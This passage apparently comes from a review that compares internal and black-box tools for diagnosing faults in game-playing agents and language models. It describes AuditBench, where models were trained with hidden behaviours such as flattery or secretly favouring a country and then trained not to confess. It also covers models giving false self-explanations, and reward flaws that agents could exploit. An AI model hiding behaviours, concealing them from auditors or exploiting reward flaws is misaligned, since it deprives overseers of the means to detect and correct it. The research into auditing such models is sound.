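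The test is circular if the scoring reward has the same flaw as the training reward. If the traffic controller's score counted only the cars passing each second, making the lights switch even faster could be counted as a repair. The evaluator would need a separate measure, such as queue length, which the design allows. LEGIBLE has the same weakness. It uses return both to choose its rules and to judge the result, so with a flawed reward it could select rules that exploit the flaw.

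Some faults don't lower the return at all, such as running right in CoinRun when every coin is at the end of its level. The repair formula would divide by roughly zero for such a fault, so an evaluator could score it only in altered levels, just as EvalXRL would test the summer-trained cooling agent in winter.

### Audits of language models

Research on language models has compared internal tools with black-box ones more directly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and then trained them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated them and made ten guesses about each hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

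The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best added tool, which raised the success rate to 58.0%, had another language model write many unfinished texts for the audited model to continue. The technique didn't help when the investigator had to write the texts itself.

Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. One tool, meant to make the model more honest by adjusting its activity, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

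Some tools that produced good clues when tested alone still failed to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues say this happened because the investigator used the tool too little, couldn't separate useful clues from noise, or didn't turn the clues into a correct guess. The failure may therefore be partly due to the investigator, and a stronger model might do better. The comparison also favoured the best black-box tools, because a second model helped write their prompts.

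*Pando* (2026) describes a stricter comparison of methods for predicting a model's behaviour, in which a black-box method has the same budget and sees the same questions and answers as each internal method. The researchers also control whether the model explains itself truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, simply using them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were false or absent, most internal methods did not beat the black-box baseline, but gradient attribution, which works like a gradient heat map, did.

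These models learned their behaviours from training designed to instil them, not from pursuing a reward in a game. Even so, the results suggest that access to a network's internals does not necessarily make its faults easier to find.

### What the tools had to beat

A fair test of an internal diagnostic would give a group without it the same agent, the same amount of time, and the freedom to change the game. None of these studies of game-playing agents did that. People learned more with the redrawn Space Invaders screens, and with the heat maps in the student survey on hint pixels, than they could from a video. ASQ-IT may be better than a fixed selection of videos, but it doesn't use the network's internals. Sequeira and Gervasio compared their videos only with one another, and Towers and colleagues compared their explanations with guessing.

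LEGIBLE was put to a tougher test, and its repaired agents outperformed agents given twice as much training. This shows that the agents had correctable weaknesses, but the corrections were chosen by return. The clearest gain from access to a model's internals over a fair baseline came from gradient attribution in *Pando*, and only when the model's own explanations were false or missing. In *AuditBench*, tools that use the model's internals did better than ordinary chat for some models, but better prompting gave a larger improvement over ordinary chat.

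The missing comparison would be easy to run for the agent that couldn't see its ship. A third group could move the ship on the screen, leave everything else in place, and check whether the agent's next action changed. If this group found the flaw as often as the people with redrawn screens, the explanations would have saved people from having to think of that test, but would not have revealed anything that only an internal diagnostic could.
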